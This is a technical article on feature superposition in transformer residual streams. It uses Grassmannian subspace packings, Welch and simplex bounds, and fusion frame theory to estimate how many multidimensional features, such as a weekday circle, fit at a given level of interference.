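# How many multidimensional features fit in a residual stream: fusion frames, Grassmannian packings and the limits of superposition

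## Features, superposition and the angles between subspaces

Superposition means that a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), such as the text being in French or the current word naming a weekday. A layer of d numbers has room for only d features that don't interfere with each other at all. Interpretability researchers suspect that large language models hold many more than that, and that the features overlap as a result. Some features also occupy a plane or a larger subspace, rather than the single direction that most accounts assume. Mathematicians have studied how far apart many small subspaces can lie inside one large space through Grassmannian packings (sets of equal-dimensional subspaces that keep the closest pair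 as far apart as possible) and fusion frames (collections of subspaces that together span the space).

### The residual stream and its directions

The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a vector of width d that the model carries from layer to layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). The vector starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, with a width of hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Many more neurons use this channel than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer, the part of a transformer block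 that processes each token's vector separately, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 have yet to read from it.

Nothing singles out the d coordinates of the stream. Rotate the vector, rotate every matrix that reads or writes it to match, and the model behaves exactly as before. So researchers look for features in directions, not in coordinates. (Inside the MLP layers the coordinates do matter, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found the neurons there to be as sparse a set of features as the learned dictionaries researchers usually train for the purpose.)

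In the simplest picture each feature i has a unit vector wᵢ and a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The stream holds x = f₁w₁ + … + f_N w_N. To read feature i, a later layer takes the inner product with wᵢ:

wᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ), with the sum over all j ≠ i.

The sum is the interference. It is zero on every input only if the directions are mutually orthogonal, and a space of width d has at most d such directions. To see why, suppose some combination c₁w₁ + … + c_N w_N of orthogonal unit vectors equals zero. Taking the inner product with wᵢ leaves only cᵢ, so every cᵢ is zero and the vectors are linearly independent. A d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent vectors, so with d + 1 features, at least two must overlap.

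### Three features in a plane

Suppose three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane at 120° to each other, so that every pair has inner product −½. If only feature 1 is active, with value t, its readout is t and the other two features each read −t/2. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes both false readings. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and note that recovery is exact at every strength. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, provided that values are never negative and only one feature is active at a time.

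Two active features are enough to distort the output. With features 1 and 2 both at value 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU returns the right pair at half strength. If one of them is at least twice as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears. The readout causes this loss. The stream still holds the exact values as long as at least one of the three features is off, and a decoder can recover them by subtracting the lowest readout from all three and multiplying by two thirds. When all three are active at the same strength, their vectors add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

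### Why sparse activity makes the trade worthwhile

The trade is a good one, then, if features seldom occur together. Most later work on the subject starts from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who trained very small networks to see when they would make it. Their model squeezes N feature values into d numbers with a matrix W and reconstructs them with the same matrix transposed, a bias and a ReLU:

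reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWf + bias).

Each feature value is zero with some fixed probability and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When zeros are rare, the trained network represents the d most important features in orthogonal directions and leaves out the others. As zeros become more common, it represents more than d features, at first in antipodal pairs (two features at opposite ends of one line) and later in triangles, pentagons and other regular figures.

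Without the ReLU, none of this happens, however sparse the features are. In a linear model, the sum of the squared inner products between features adds to the loss, and this increase always exceeds the reduction from representing an extra feature. When features are very sparse, most of the loss that depends on their arrangement comes from inputs with exactly one active feature. On those inputs, the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so negative interference adds no loss. A slightly negative bias can do the same for small positive interference, but it also shrinks the active feature's output.

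Shi and colleagues quantify the tradeoff for two on/off features that share a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The ReLU readout fails only when both are on, so the total expected squared error is 2p². If the dimension represents only one feature and the other is dropped, the error is p. At p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 from dropping a feature. The best linear readout of the shared dimension explains only half of each feature's variance, however small p becomes.

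Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to real networks, and thought the tidy polytopes were at least partly a quirk of the toy model. The definition of superposition has since become stricter. Shi and colleagues use the term only if the feature directions overlap and a single decoder recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. The second condition matters a lot for any claim about capacity, because fitting many vectors into a space is much easier than recovering them all.

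### A feature that needs a plane

One direction is not enough for every feature. The days of the week run in a cycle, and on a line Sunday and Monday end up far apart or the order breaks somewhere else. On a circle every day has both its neighbours beside it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such a circle in the activations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days in calendar order. By intervening on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also gathered evidence that the models compute with it when a task calls for arithmetic on weekdays. A circle spans a plane, so this feature has dimension b = 2. (Their formal definition asks, roughly, that no rotation split the feature into parts that are independent or never active together.)

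The circle for days of the week now looks less continuous than it did. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3° along the circle, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Prompts that hedged between two days moved it inwards rather than towards the other day. Gupta et al. conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

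That doesn't change the count of subspaces, since seven points around a circle still span a plane, but it does affect how much interference the feature can tolerate. If a later layer only has to tell seven equally spaced days apart, it misreads a day only when interference pushes the point past the line halfway to the next day, 25.7° around the circle. The shortest push that does this is sin 25.7° ≈ 0.43 of the circle's radius. If the exact angle carried information, any sideways push would corrupt it. Real activations do vary on this scale. In text from the web, Gupta and colleagues measured a typical scatter of 0.65 radii around each day's average position, which fell to 0.23 after they subtracted whatever a given context added to all seven days alike. That shared part could well be interference from other features in the same passage, though they did not test where it comes from.

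The ReLU trick from the three-vector example does not carry over easily to planes. A value that goes all the way round a circle leaks into an overlapping plane with both positive and negative signs, so no placement of the two planes makes the leak always negative. We can still control the size of the leak, but we need a way to measure how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other.

### Projections and principal angles

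Take a feature that occupies a subspace of dimension b, and let U be a d×b matrix whose columns are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The feature contributes Uz to the stream, where z holds its b coordinates (for a weekday, the two numbers that give the point on the circle), and Uᵀx reads them back. The matrix P = UUᵀ is the projection onto the subspace: it keeps the part of x that lies inside and discards the rest. It is the same whichever basis one picks, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is b. Now let a second feature be active, with basis V, coordinates y and projection Q = VVᵀ. The readout of the first becomes

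Uᵀx = z + UᵀVy.

The b×b matrix UᵀV has taken over the job of the single number wᵢ·wⱼ.

Its entries depend on the choice of bases, but the principal angles do not. Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996), in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*, define them one at a time. Find the unit vector in one subspace and the unit vector in the other that make the smallest possible angle, θ₁. Then look only at vectors perpendicular to those two within their own subspaces, find the smallest angle again, and continue until there are b angles. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀV, the factors by which the matrix shrinks vectors along its own axes. Three measures come out of them:

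- The overlap is cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_b, which equals the trace of PQ.
- The largest cosine, δ, is cos θ₁. For a whole collection it is the value for the worst pair.
- The chordal distance is the square root of b minus the overlap, or equivalently of sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_b.

Sloane (1998), in *Packing Planes in Four Dimensions and Other Mysteries*, explains that the chordal distance gets its name because it is the straight-line distance between the matrices P and Q, divided by √2.

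For a worked pair, take two of the three planes in Conway, Hardin and Sloane's best arrangement of three planes in four dimensions. The first has the basis (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2. The second has (1, 0, −½, √3/2)/√2 and (0, 1, −√3/2, −½)/√2. Multiplying out, UᵀV has the rows (¼, −√3/4) and (√3/4, ¼), which is a rotation by 60° followed by a halving. Both singular values are therefore ½ and both principal angles are 60°. The overlap is ¼ + ¼ = ½, the largest cosine is ½, and the squared chordal distance is 2 − ½ = 3/2. (The overlap is also the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, so one can get it without finding the angles. The largest cosine takes more work: no two of the basis vectors above have an inner product as large as ½.)

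If the first plane contains an idealised weekday circle and the second contains another circular feature of the same radius, the second feature shifts the weekday reading by half a radius whenever both are active. This exceeds 0.43 of a radius, the limit below which the reading always stays nearest to the correct day. For about a third of the possible shift directions, the reading lands nearest to the wrong day.

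### Average overlap and the worst cosine

Pairs of planes can agree on one measure and differ on another.

| Principal angles | Overlap | Largest cosine | Squared chordal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°, 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 45°, 90° | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| 30°, 90° | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| 26.6°, 90° | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.20 |

The first two rows have the same overlap. If the second feature's value is a unit vector y in a random direction, the mean squared length of the leak UᵀVy is the overlap divided by b, which is ¼ in both cases. But with angles of 60° and 60° the leak always has length ½, while with 45° and 90° its length ranges from 0 to 0.71, depending on the direction of y. The maximum length of the leak is the largest cosine, which the overlap alone does not determine.

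The third row comes from the best three planes that Conway and colleagues found under a different measure, the geodesic distance. This is the square root of the sum of the squared angles. By that measure, planes at 30° and 90° are farther apart than planes at 60° and 60°, even though the first pair interferes more, both on average and in the worst case. So the chordal distance seems the better guide for features. Conway and colleagues preferred it because the geodesic distance has kinks that caused problems in their optimisation. The last row is the angle pair in a best-known packing of six planes, where the two distances agree. For any two planes in that packing, each has a direction perpendicular to the other and a direction that leaks 89% of its length into the other.

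The two measures constrain each other, since δ² ≤ overlap ≤ bδ² for any pair. A small largest cosine therefore forces a small overlap. A small overlap limits the largest cosine less tightly, because the cosine may be as large as the square root of the overlap, which for larger b can be far above the typical leak. Elhage and colleagues note that, for one-dimensional features, their linear toy model is penalized for the sum of squared inner products, whereas compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, often works with the maximum. Engels and colleagues use the worst case for subspaces, and call two of them δ-orthogonal if no unit vector in one has an inner product above δ in absolute value with any unit vector in the other.

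The gap widens when many features are active. Suppose k = 50 features of unit length are active at once and no pair of their subspaces has a cosine above 0.05. If the leaks from the other 49 features into one feature all line up, they add to as much as 49 × 0.05 = 2.45, more than twice that feature's own length. If the features' values point in independent random directions, the squares of the leaks add instead, and the typical total is at most √49 × 0.05 = 0.35, small enough that the weekday could usually still be read correctly from its circle.

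For a residual stream of width d, it remains to ask how many b-dimensional subspaces fit, given a limit on their overlap or on their largest cosine, and how much interference remains when N such subspaces are arranged as well as possible.

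## Packing lines, then planes: the distance bounds of 1973 to 1996

For one-dimensional features, mathematicians have had a lower limit on the worst overlap since the 1970s. It came from communication engineering, where some systems need sets of signals with little correlation between any two of them. Welch and Scholtz (1976), in *Research in Communication Theory*, summarise a lower bound on the largest correlation in such a set, which Welch had published two years before. Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames*, state it for N unit vectors in a space of width d, with N at least d:

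largest (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

This is the Welch bound. For N = d the right side is zero, and an orthonormal basis attains it. For N = d + 1 it is 1/d², so the worst pair has a cosine of at least 1/d in absolute value. Three vectors at 120° in a plane have inner products of −½, which matches 1/d in absolute value, so no three lines in a plane can be farther apart. As N grows further, the right side approaches 1/d from below. At d = 4096, adding a 4,097th feature means some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.00024 in absolute value, and even for millions of features the bound guarantees no more than 0.0156. The true worst cosine keeps rising with N as the space gets crowded, so the bound becomes loose when N is very large.

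### Subspaces that meet at a single angle

Lemmens and Seidel had already moved from lines to larger subspaces in *Equi-isoclinic Subspaces of Euclidean Spaces* (1973). Two b-dimensional subspaces are isoclinic if all b principal angles between them are equal. The matrix UᵀV is then a rotation or reflection multiplied by the common cosine, as it was for the planes at 60° and 60°. A collection is equi-isoclinic if every pair is isoclinic with the same cosine δ.

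Hoggar, in *New sets of equi-isoclinic n-planes from old*, gives Lemmens and Seidel's limit on the size of such a collection:

N ≤ d(1 − δ²) / (b − dδ²), provided that dδ² < b.

For planes in four dimensions with a cosine of ½, this comes to 4 × ¾ / (2 − 1) = 3. Solving the inequality for δ² gives

δ² ≥ (Nb − d) / (d(N − 1)),

and for b = 1 this is Welch's formula. But a trained network has no obvious reason to make all the angles between two features equal, so for a residual stream we need a floor that holds for any collection of subspaces.

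### A floor for any collection

Fickus and colleagues derive one in a few lines. Let P₁, …, P_N be the projections onto N subspaces of dimension b, and let S be their sum. They compute the squared Frobenius norm of S (the sum of its squared entries) in two ways.

For a symmetric matrix, the squared Frobenius norm is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Each projection has trace b, so S has trace Nb, and its d eigenvalues add up to Nb. The squares of d numbers with a given total add up to the least when the numbers are all equal. Here that means Nb/d each, so

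‖S‖² ≥ d × (Nb/d)² = N²b²/d.

The squared norm is also the trace of S × S. Multiplying out the sum gives one term, trace(PᵢPⱼ), for every ordered pair of subspaces. The N terms with i = j equal b each. The other N(N − 1) terms are the overlaps between different subspaces, so

‖S‖² = Nb + N(N − 1) × (average overlap).

Putting the two together and solving for the average overlap gives

average overlap ≥ (N²b²/d − Nb) / (N(N − 1)) = b(Nb − d) / (d(N − 1)).

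The largest overlap is at least the average overlap, so the same lower bound applies to it. As N grows, this bound tends to b²/d.

The squared chordal distance is b minus the overlap, so the floor on the overlap becomes a ceiling on the distance of the closest pair:

smallest squared chordal distance ≤ (b(d − b)/d) × N/(N − 1).

This is the simplex bound, which Conway and colleagues derived in a different way. A collection meets it exactly when all eigenvalues of S are equal, which makes the collection a tight fusion frame, and all pairs have the same overlap. A collection with equal overlaps also has equal chordal distances, so it is called equi-chordal.

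The floor on the largest cosine follows from the overlap floor, because the overlap of any pair is at most bδ²:

δ² ≥ (Nb − d) / (d(N − 1)), which tends to b/d.

So even without the assumption of equal angles, Lemmens and Seidel's inequality gives a lower bound of about √(b/d) on the largest cosine. A collection attains the exact bound only if it is tight and equi-isoclinic.

A randomly oriented b-dimensional subspace has a projection that is on average (b/d) times the identity, so its expected overlap with any fixed b-dimensional subspace is exactly b²/d. The limits above therefore imply that, for large N, no arrangement has an average overlap noticeably below that of random subspaces. Careful placement can still narrow the spread around the average, so that no pair overlaps much more than the rest. An average overlap near b²/d in a trained network would not be evidence that training had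 arranged the features well.

A real layer presumably mixes features of different dimensions. *Tight p-fusion frames* (Bachoc and Ehler, 2012) extends the floor to that case. If N equally weighted subspaces have dimensions that add up to m, some pair has an overlap of at least m(m − d)/(dN(N − 1)). With nine lines for every plane, the average dimension is 1.1, and the floor tends to 1.1²/d = 1.21/d as N grows. This floor is probably less informative than the one for equal dimensions, because a collection meets it only if every pair overlaps equally, whatever the dimensions of the two subspaces. The expected overlap of two random subspaces is the product of their dimensions divided by d, so planes tend to overlap more than lines.

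### Three planes in four dimensions

Three planes in four dimensions with all principal angles at 60° meet both floors. With N = 3, b = 2 and d = 4, the floor on the overlap is 2 × (6 − 4)/(4 × 3 − 4) = ½, and the floor on the squared largest cosine is (6 − 4)/8 = ¼. These planes have an overlap of ½ and a largest cosine of ½, whose square is ¼, so no other three planes in four dimensions do better on either measure.

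One can also check tightness by hand. Each plane consists of the vectors (v, Rv), where v is any vector in ℝ² and R is a fixed rotation by 0°, 120° or 240°. Its projection matrix, written in 2×2 blocks, has ½I in both diagonal blocks and ½R and its transpose in the other two. The three rotations are evenly spaced, so they add up to zero. The off-diagonal blocks therefore cancel when the projections are added, and the sum S is 1.5 times the identity. The squared norm of S is 4 × 1.5² = 9, which equals N²b²/d = 36/4.

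Conway and colleagues' packing also comes, in different coordinates, from the three vectors at 120°. Replacing each coordinate of a vector with that number times the 2×2 identity matrix turns the vector into a basis for a plane in four dimensions. The cosine between any two vectors becomes the cosine of both principal angles between the planes. Lemmens and Seidel had already used this tensor construction, which turns N lines in e dimensions into N isoclinic subspaces of dimension b in b·e dimensions.

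Six planes in four dimensions can meet the overlap floor but not the floor on the largest cosine. The overlap floor is 2 × (12 − 4)/(4 × 5) = 0.8, and the best-known packing, with angles of 26.6° and 90°, meets it. The largest cosine in that packing is 0.89, far above the floor of 0.63. No six planes can reach 0.63, because they would have to be equi-isoclinic. Iverson and O (2025), in *Dimension-counting bounds for equi-isoclinic subspaces*, recall that when d = 2b, the largest equi-isoclinic collection has two more members than the Radon–Hurwitz number of b, which depends only on the largest power of 2 dividing b. For b = 2 the number is 2, so at most four planes in four dimensions can be equi-isoclinic.

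### Subspaces as points on a sphere

Conway and colleagues came to the simplex bound through numerical experiments. According to Sloane, the statistician Dianne Cook had asked for well-separated planes in four dimensions, and the group adapted a program it had used to spread points on spheres. For N planes, with N from three to eight and also ten, the largest minimum squared distance the program found was N/(N − 1). The ten planes were all equally far apart, like the corners of a regular simplex (the triangle, the tetrahedron and their analogues in higher dimensions). This was odd, because a simplex with ten corners needs nine dimensions, and the space of all planes in four dimensions has only four.

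They then wrote a program to find the lowest dimension in which ordinary points could reproduce the chordal distances of each packing. The answer appeared to be d(d + 1)/2 − 1, whatever the value of b. After discussions with Colin Mallows they found the reason: one can replace each subspace by its projection matrix. A symmetric d×d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and the requirement that the trace be b removes one of them. Call the remaining dimension D. Subtracting (b/d)I from each projection leaves a matrix of trace zero, whose squared length is

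b − 2b²/d + b²/d = b(d − b)/d.

Each subspace corresponds to a point on the same sphere in D dimensions. The inner product of two points is the overlap of their subspaces minus b²/d, so two subspaces overlap by less than b²/d exactly when their points are more than 90° apart as seen from the centre.

Packing subspaces is now a restricted case of packing points on a sphere. Rankin proved two limits for that problem in 1955, one of which holds for any number of points. Let q₁, …, q_N be the points, rescaled to unit length. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, and it equals N plus the sum of the N(N − 1) inner products between different points. The average inner product is therefore at least −1/(N − 1), and so is the largest. Multiplying this bound by b(d − b)/d and adding b²/d gives the overlap floor again. Equality requires every inner product to be −1/(N − 1), so the points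 form a regular simplex.

A simplex with N corners spans N − 1 dimensions, and only D are available, so N can be at most D + 1 = d(d + 1)/2. The limit is 10 subspaces in four dimensions and 8,390,656 in 4096. Bachoc and Ehler proved that the same limit applies to any collection of distinct subspaces with equal overlaps, even if their dimensions differ. Most trace-zero matrices of the right length are not shifted projections, so a simplex may fit on the sphere even if no set of subspaces can form it.

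### Beyond d(d + 1)/2 subspaces

Rankin's other limit applies when N is at least D + 2, and it says that some pair of points must be at most 90° apart. The conditions c₁q₁ + … + c_Nq_N = 0 and c₁ + … + c_N = 0 give D + 1 linear equations in at least D + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution in which the coefficients are not all zero. Since the coefficients sum to zero, some are positive and some are negative. Moving the terms with negative coefficients to the other side of the first equation writes the same vector in two ways. The inner product of the two sides is the vector's squared length, and it is a sum of inner products between different points, with positive weights. If every pair of points were more than 90° apart, this squared length would be negative, which is impossible.

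For subspaces, an angle of 90° or less between two points means an overlap of at least b²/d. The squared chordal distance of the closest pair is then at most b(d − b)/d, which is called the orthoplex bound. An orthoplex is a generalised octahedron with 2D corners, one at each end of D perpendicular axes, so the bound can be attained only when N is at most 2D = (d − 1)(d + 2). For larger N the bound still holds, but the squared distance of the closest pair is always below it.

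Conway and colleagues found two full orthoplexes, one of 18 planes in four dimensions and the other of 70 four-dimensional subspaces of eight-dimensional space. Both show that subspaces with a small overlap can still share directions. The 70 subspaces are built from two starting subspaces by coordinate permutations and sign changes. Every pair has an overlap of 2 or 0, which never exceeds b²/d = 16/8 = 2, so the packing is optimal in chordal distance. In some pairs, though, the principal angles are 0°, 0°, 90° and 90°, so the two subspaces share a whole plane. A feature whose value lies in that plane would appear in the other feature's readout at full strength. If all principal angles must be equal, both within each pair and across pairs, the Radon–Hurwitz formula allows only six four-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions.

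The 18 planes have the same defect, since some pairs share a line. But Conway and colleagues also reported what seemed to be a 29-dimensional family of sets of 18 planes that all meet the bound. The angles in a typical member of this family show no pattern. So minimising the largest overlap can leave the largest cosine almost undetermined.

### The floors at the widths of language models

In the table, d = 768 is the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, and d = 4096 is that of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

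| Width d | Feature dimension b | Mutually orthogonal subspaces | Cosine floor when Nb ≈ 2d | Cosine floor, large N | Overlap floor, large N | Simplex bound attainable at most up to N = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 768 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.0013 | 295,296 |
| 768 | 3 | 256 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.012 | 295,296 |
| 768 | 16 | 48 | 0.103 | 0.144 | 0.333 | 295,296 |
| 4096 | 1 | 4,096 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.00024 | 8,390,656 |
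| 4096 | 3 | 1,365 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.0022 | 8,390,656 |
| 4096 | 16 | 256 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 8,390,656 |

The floor on the cosine rises quickly as features are added, then flattens. Suppose the features' dimensions add up to r times the stream's, so that Nb = rd. For large N, the floor on δ² is then close to (b/d)(1 − 1/r). The cosine floor reaches 71% of its limiting value at r = 2 and 95% at r = 10. Beyond r = 10, adding features barely raises it. The floor still depends on the dimension of each feature, and is four times as high for 16-dimensional features as for lines.

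The floor on the squared cosine also changes little at the counts in the last column. For lines in 768 dimensions, it is exactly 1/770 at N = 295,296, and the orthoplex bound raises it to 1/768 when one more line is added. Perfectly equal spacing is impossible beyond these counts, but they are not the capacity of a layer.

### Which packings exist

The best-documented packings with the maximum number of members have subspaces far too large for the features we care about. Shor and Sloane extended the 70 subspaces to a family that meets the orthoplex bound with (d − 1)(d + 2) subspaces of dimension d/2 whenever d is a power of 2. At width 4096, that is 16,781,310 subspaces of dimension 2048. They also extended a set of 28 three-dimensional subspaces in seven dimensions. That family meets the simplex bound with d(d + 1)/2 subspaces of dimension (d − 1)/2 when d is 3 or a prime one less than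 a multiple of 8.

For features of small dimension, the tensor construction is more useful. King (2019), in *Constructing Subspace Packings from Other Packings*, proved that it preserves tightness, equal overlaps and equal angles. But a packing that meets the orthoplex bound loses its optimality. Applied to the 18 planes with a 2×2 identity, the construction gives 18 four-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions, with a largest overlap of 2. A simplex in eight dimensions can have up to 36 subspaces, so the relevant floor for 18 is the simplex floor of 1.88.

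Real planes can also be obtained from complex lines. A line in a complex space of dimension e is a plane in a real space of dimension 2e, and two such planes are always isoclinic. Hoggar used this correspondence to produce new equi-isoclinic collections. It also means that the online tables of the best known packings of complex lines, announced in *Game of Sloanes* (2019), describe packings of real planes.

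With these two constructions we can get very close to the floors at width 4096. Fickus and colleagues mention mutually unbiased bases, which are orthonormal bases of an e-dimensional space such that any two vectors from different bases have a squared inner product of 1/e. A complex space of dimension e contains e + 1 such bases when e is a prime power. For e = 2048 this gives 2048 × 2049 = 4,196,352 complex lines, each of which is a plane in 4096 real dimensions. Any two of these planes are either orthogonal or isoclinic with a cosine of 1/√2048 ≈ 0.0221. The exact floor for that many planes is only about 0.02% lower. Starting from e = 256 and tensoring with an 8×8 identity gives 65,792 subspaces of dimension 16, with no cosine above 1/16.

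So a stream of width 4096 has room for over four million planes at essentially the smallest possible worst cosine. With 50 circular features of equal radius active at once, the typical total leak into one of them is at most 0.15 radii, well below the 0.43 at which an idealised weekday reading can go wrong. The worst case is still 1.08 radii, too large for a simple readout. It is unclear whether a network could learn such an arrangement, since the construction relies on exact algebraic structure.

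For most other combinations of N, b and d, the evidence is numerical. Conway and colleagues searched up to 16 dimensions, with b at most 3 and N at most 55, and more than 750 of their packings came within one part in ten million of a bound. They warned against taking every such case as exact. For 27 planes in ten dimensions, the computed distance matched the simplex bound to 14 decimal places. For 28 planes it fell short in the eighth or ninth place, and they could not tell whether a packing that meets the bound exactly lay nearby. Their experiments strongly suggested that 15 planes in five dimensions cannot meet the bound, although the count limit would allow it. Packings that miss the bound often still come close to it. Their best 50 planes in ten dimensions have a largest overlap of 0.400, against a floor of 0.367.

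King (2019), in *New Constructions and Characterizations of Flat and Almost Flat Grassmannian Fusion Frames*, built infinite families of equi-chordal tight collections from difference sets, which are subsets of a finite group whose differences are evenly distributed. She also noted that no such collection exists for many combinations of N, b and d. In 2017, Fickus and colleagues did not know whether every tight equi-isoclinic collection has the same parameters as one that the tensor construction yields over the same number field. Iverson and O point to a counterexample, a collection of six planes in four complex dimensions. A tensor construction with these parameters would need six equiangular lines in two complex dimensions, where at most four exist.

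Iverson and O also found a floor on the largest cosine that is stronger when the subspaces are few and large relative to the space. If all cosines are at most δ, any k of the subspaces are linearly independent if (k − 1)δ < 1. But k subspaces of dimension b cannot be independent when kb > d, so δ must be at least 1/⌊d/b⌋ whenever N > d/b > 1. For five three-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions, this raises the floor from 0.47 to 0.5. For b = 3 at width 4096, it gives only 1/1365, far below the floor in the table.

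Their new limit on equi-isoclinic collections likewise matters most when b is a sizeable share of d. It replaces Lemmens and Seidel's count of d(d + 1)/2 − b(b + 1)/2 + 1 with

N ≤ d(d + 1)/2 − 3b(b + 1)/2 + 3.

For four-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions, this lowers the limit from 27 to 9, while the true maximum is 6. For b = 3 at width 4096, the limit is 8,390,641, only 15 below the number in the table. The exact maximum is still mostly unknown, apart from special cases such as d = 2b.

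These counts depend on which quantity must be equal for every pair. Equal overlaps allow at most d(d + 1)/2 subspaces. *Equiangular subspaces in Euclidean spaces* (2017) extends earlier work on the smallest principal angle between planes, and shows that for a class of angle measures the maximum number of b-dimensional subspaces grows like d²ᵇ, or d⁴ for planes. Far fewer fit if the common angle must stay fixed as d grows. Balla, Dräxler and colleagues (2017) proved that for any fixed angle and large enough d, at most 2d − 2 lines can meet pairwise at that angle.

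Keeping interference low does not require equal angles. In eight dimensions, at most 28 lines can be equiangular, with a cosine of 1/3. Conway and colleagues found 28 lines with unequal angles whose largest cosine is slightly smaller. The cosines in a layer only need to stay below some tolerance, and for a fixed tolerance the number of subspaces that fit grows exponentially with d.

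## Fusion frames and the sharing of dimensions, from 2004

The packing bounds describe the closest pair in a collection of subspaces. A feature's readout, however, collects leaks from every other active feature, and the total depends on S, the sum of all the projections. Fusion frame theory studies this sum. Casazza and Kutyniok (2004), in *Frames of subspaces*, introduced the central definition. Subspaces with projections P₁, …, P_N form a fusion frame if there are positive numbers A and B such that, for every vector x,

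A‖x‖² ≤ ‖P₁x‖² + … + ‖P_Nx‖² ≤ B‖x‖².

The expression in the middle equals x·Sx. The best possible A is therefore the smallest eigenvalue of S, and the best possible B is the largest. S is the fusion frame operator, and A and B are the frame bounds. In d dimensions, A is positive exactly when the subspaces together span the space, so almost any large collection qualifies. The interesting question is how close A and B are. If they are equal, the frame is tight, S is A times the identity, and comparing traces gives A = Nb/d. (The original definition also covers infinite-dimensional spaces and gives each subspace a weight.)

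In three dimensions, the xy-plane and the xz-plane both contain the x-axis, but only one contains the y-axis and only one the z-axis, so S is diagonal with entries 2, 1 and 1. The frame bounds are 1 and 2. Adding the yz-plane makes all three entries 2, so the frame becomes tight and every vector is half the sum of its three projections.

Casazza and Kutyniok wanted a definition that lets one choose a frame inside each subspace and combine these frames into a frame for the whole space. If each of these frames is an orthonormal basis, the Nb basis vectors, treated as separate lines, have the same operator S and the same bounds as the subspaces. Results about lines therefore often apply to subspaces through their basis vectors.

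Engineers needed something like this when no single device could measure the whole signal. *Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings* (Kutyniok, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2007) describes networks of cheap sensors that monitor temperature, sound or vibration over a large area. The sensors are grouped into clusters, and each cluster processes its own readings and sends the result to a central station, which combines the results. Each cluster measures only the part of the signal in its own subspace, but the subspaces overlap, so the station can still estimate the signal when a battery dies or a message is lost.

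### Estimating one signal from many projections

In their model the signal is a random vector x with mean zero. Cluster i delivers Pᵢx plus independent noise, which has variance n in every direction. The station then applies the linear estimator with the smallest mean squared error. If the coordinates of x are uncorrelated and all have variance v, the covariance matrix of the error is the inverse of I/v + S/n. Its trace is the mean squared error:

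1/(1/v + λ₁/n) + … + 1/(1/v + λ_d/n),

where λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of S.

Each eigenvalue measures how thoroughly the clusters cover one direction, and the eigenvalues always add up to Nb. Extra coverage helps less in a direction that already has plenty, so moving coverage from a well-covered direction to a poorly covered one lowers the total error. The error is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, meaning the frame is tight. It is then dvn/(n + vNb/d).

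Kutyniok and colleagues state this result for signals with any covariance, but they argue for it by comparing frames with the same upper bound B. If we fix the total Nb instead, and the signal varies more in some directions than in others, it is better to measure those directions more often, so a tight frame is no longer the best choice.

One of their examples has nine planes in six dimensions, made from short vectors of a lattice. Both principal angles between any two of the planes are 60°. Here Nb/d = 3. With v = n = 1, the signal has a total variance of 6, and the estimator reduces the error to 6/(1 + 3) = 1.5.

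### When subspaces go missing

For a tight frame, the best estimator projects each measurement onto its own subspace, adds up the results and multiplies by α = v/(vA + n). Now suppose that some clusters fail. Computing a new estimator for every pattern of failures would be too expensive, so the station keeps the old one and enters zeros for the missing measurements. If P_L is the sum of the projections of the lost subspaces, the error grows by

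α² (v·tr(P_L²) + n·tr(P_L)).

For one lost subspace this comes to α²(v + n)b. Only the subspace's dimension matters, so if all the subspaces have the same dimension, losing any one of them adds the same error. Losing two adds twice that amount plus 2α²v times their overlap. In the example with nine planes, losing one adds 0.25 to the error and losing two adds 0.5625, of which 0.0625 comes from the overlap.

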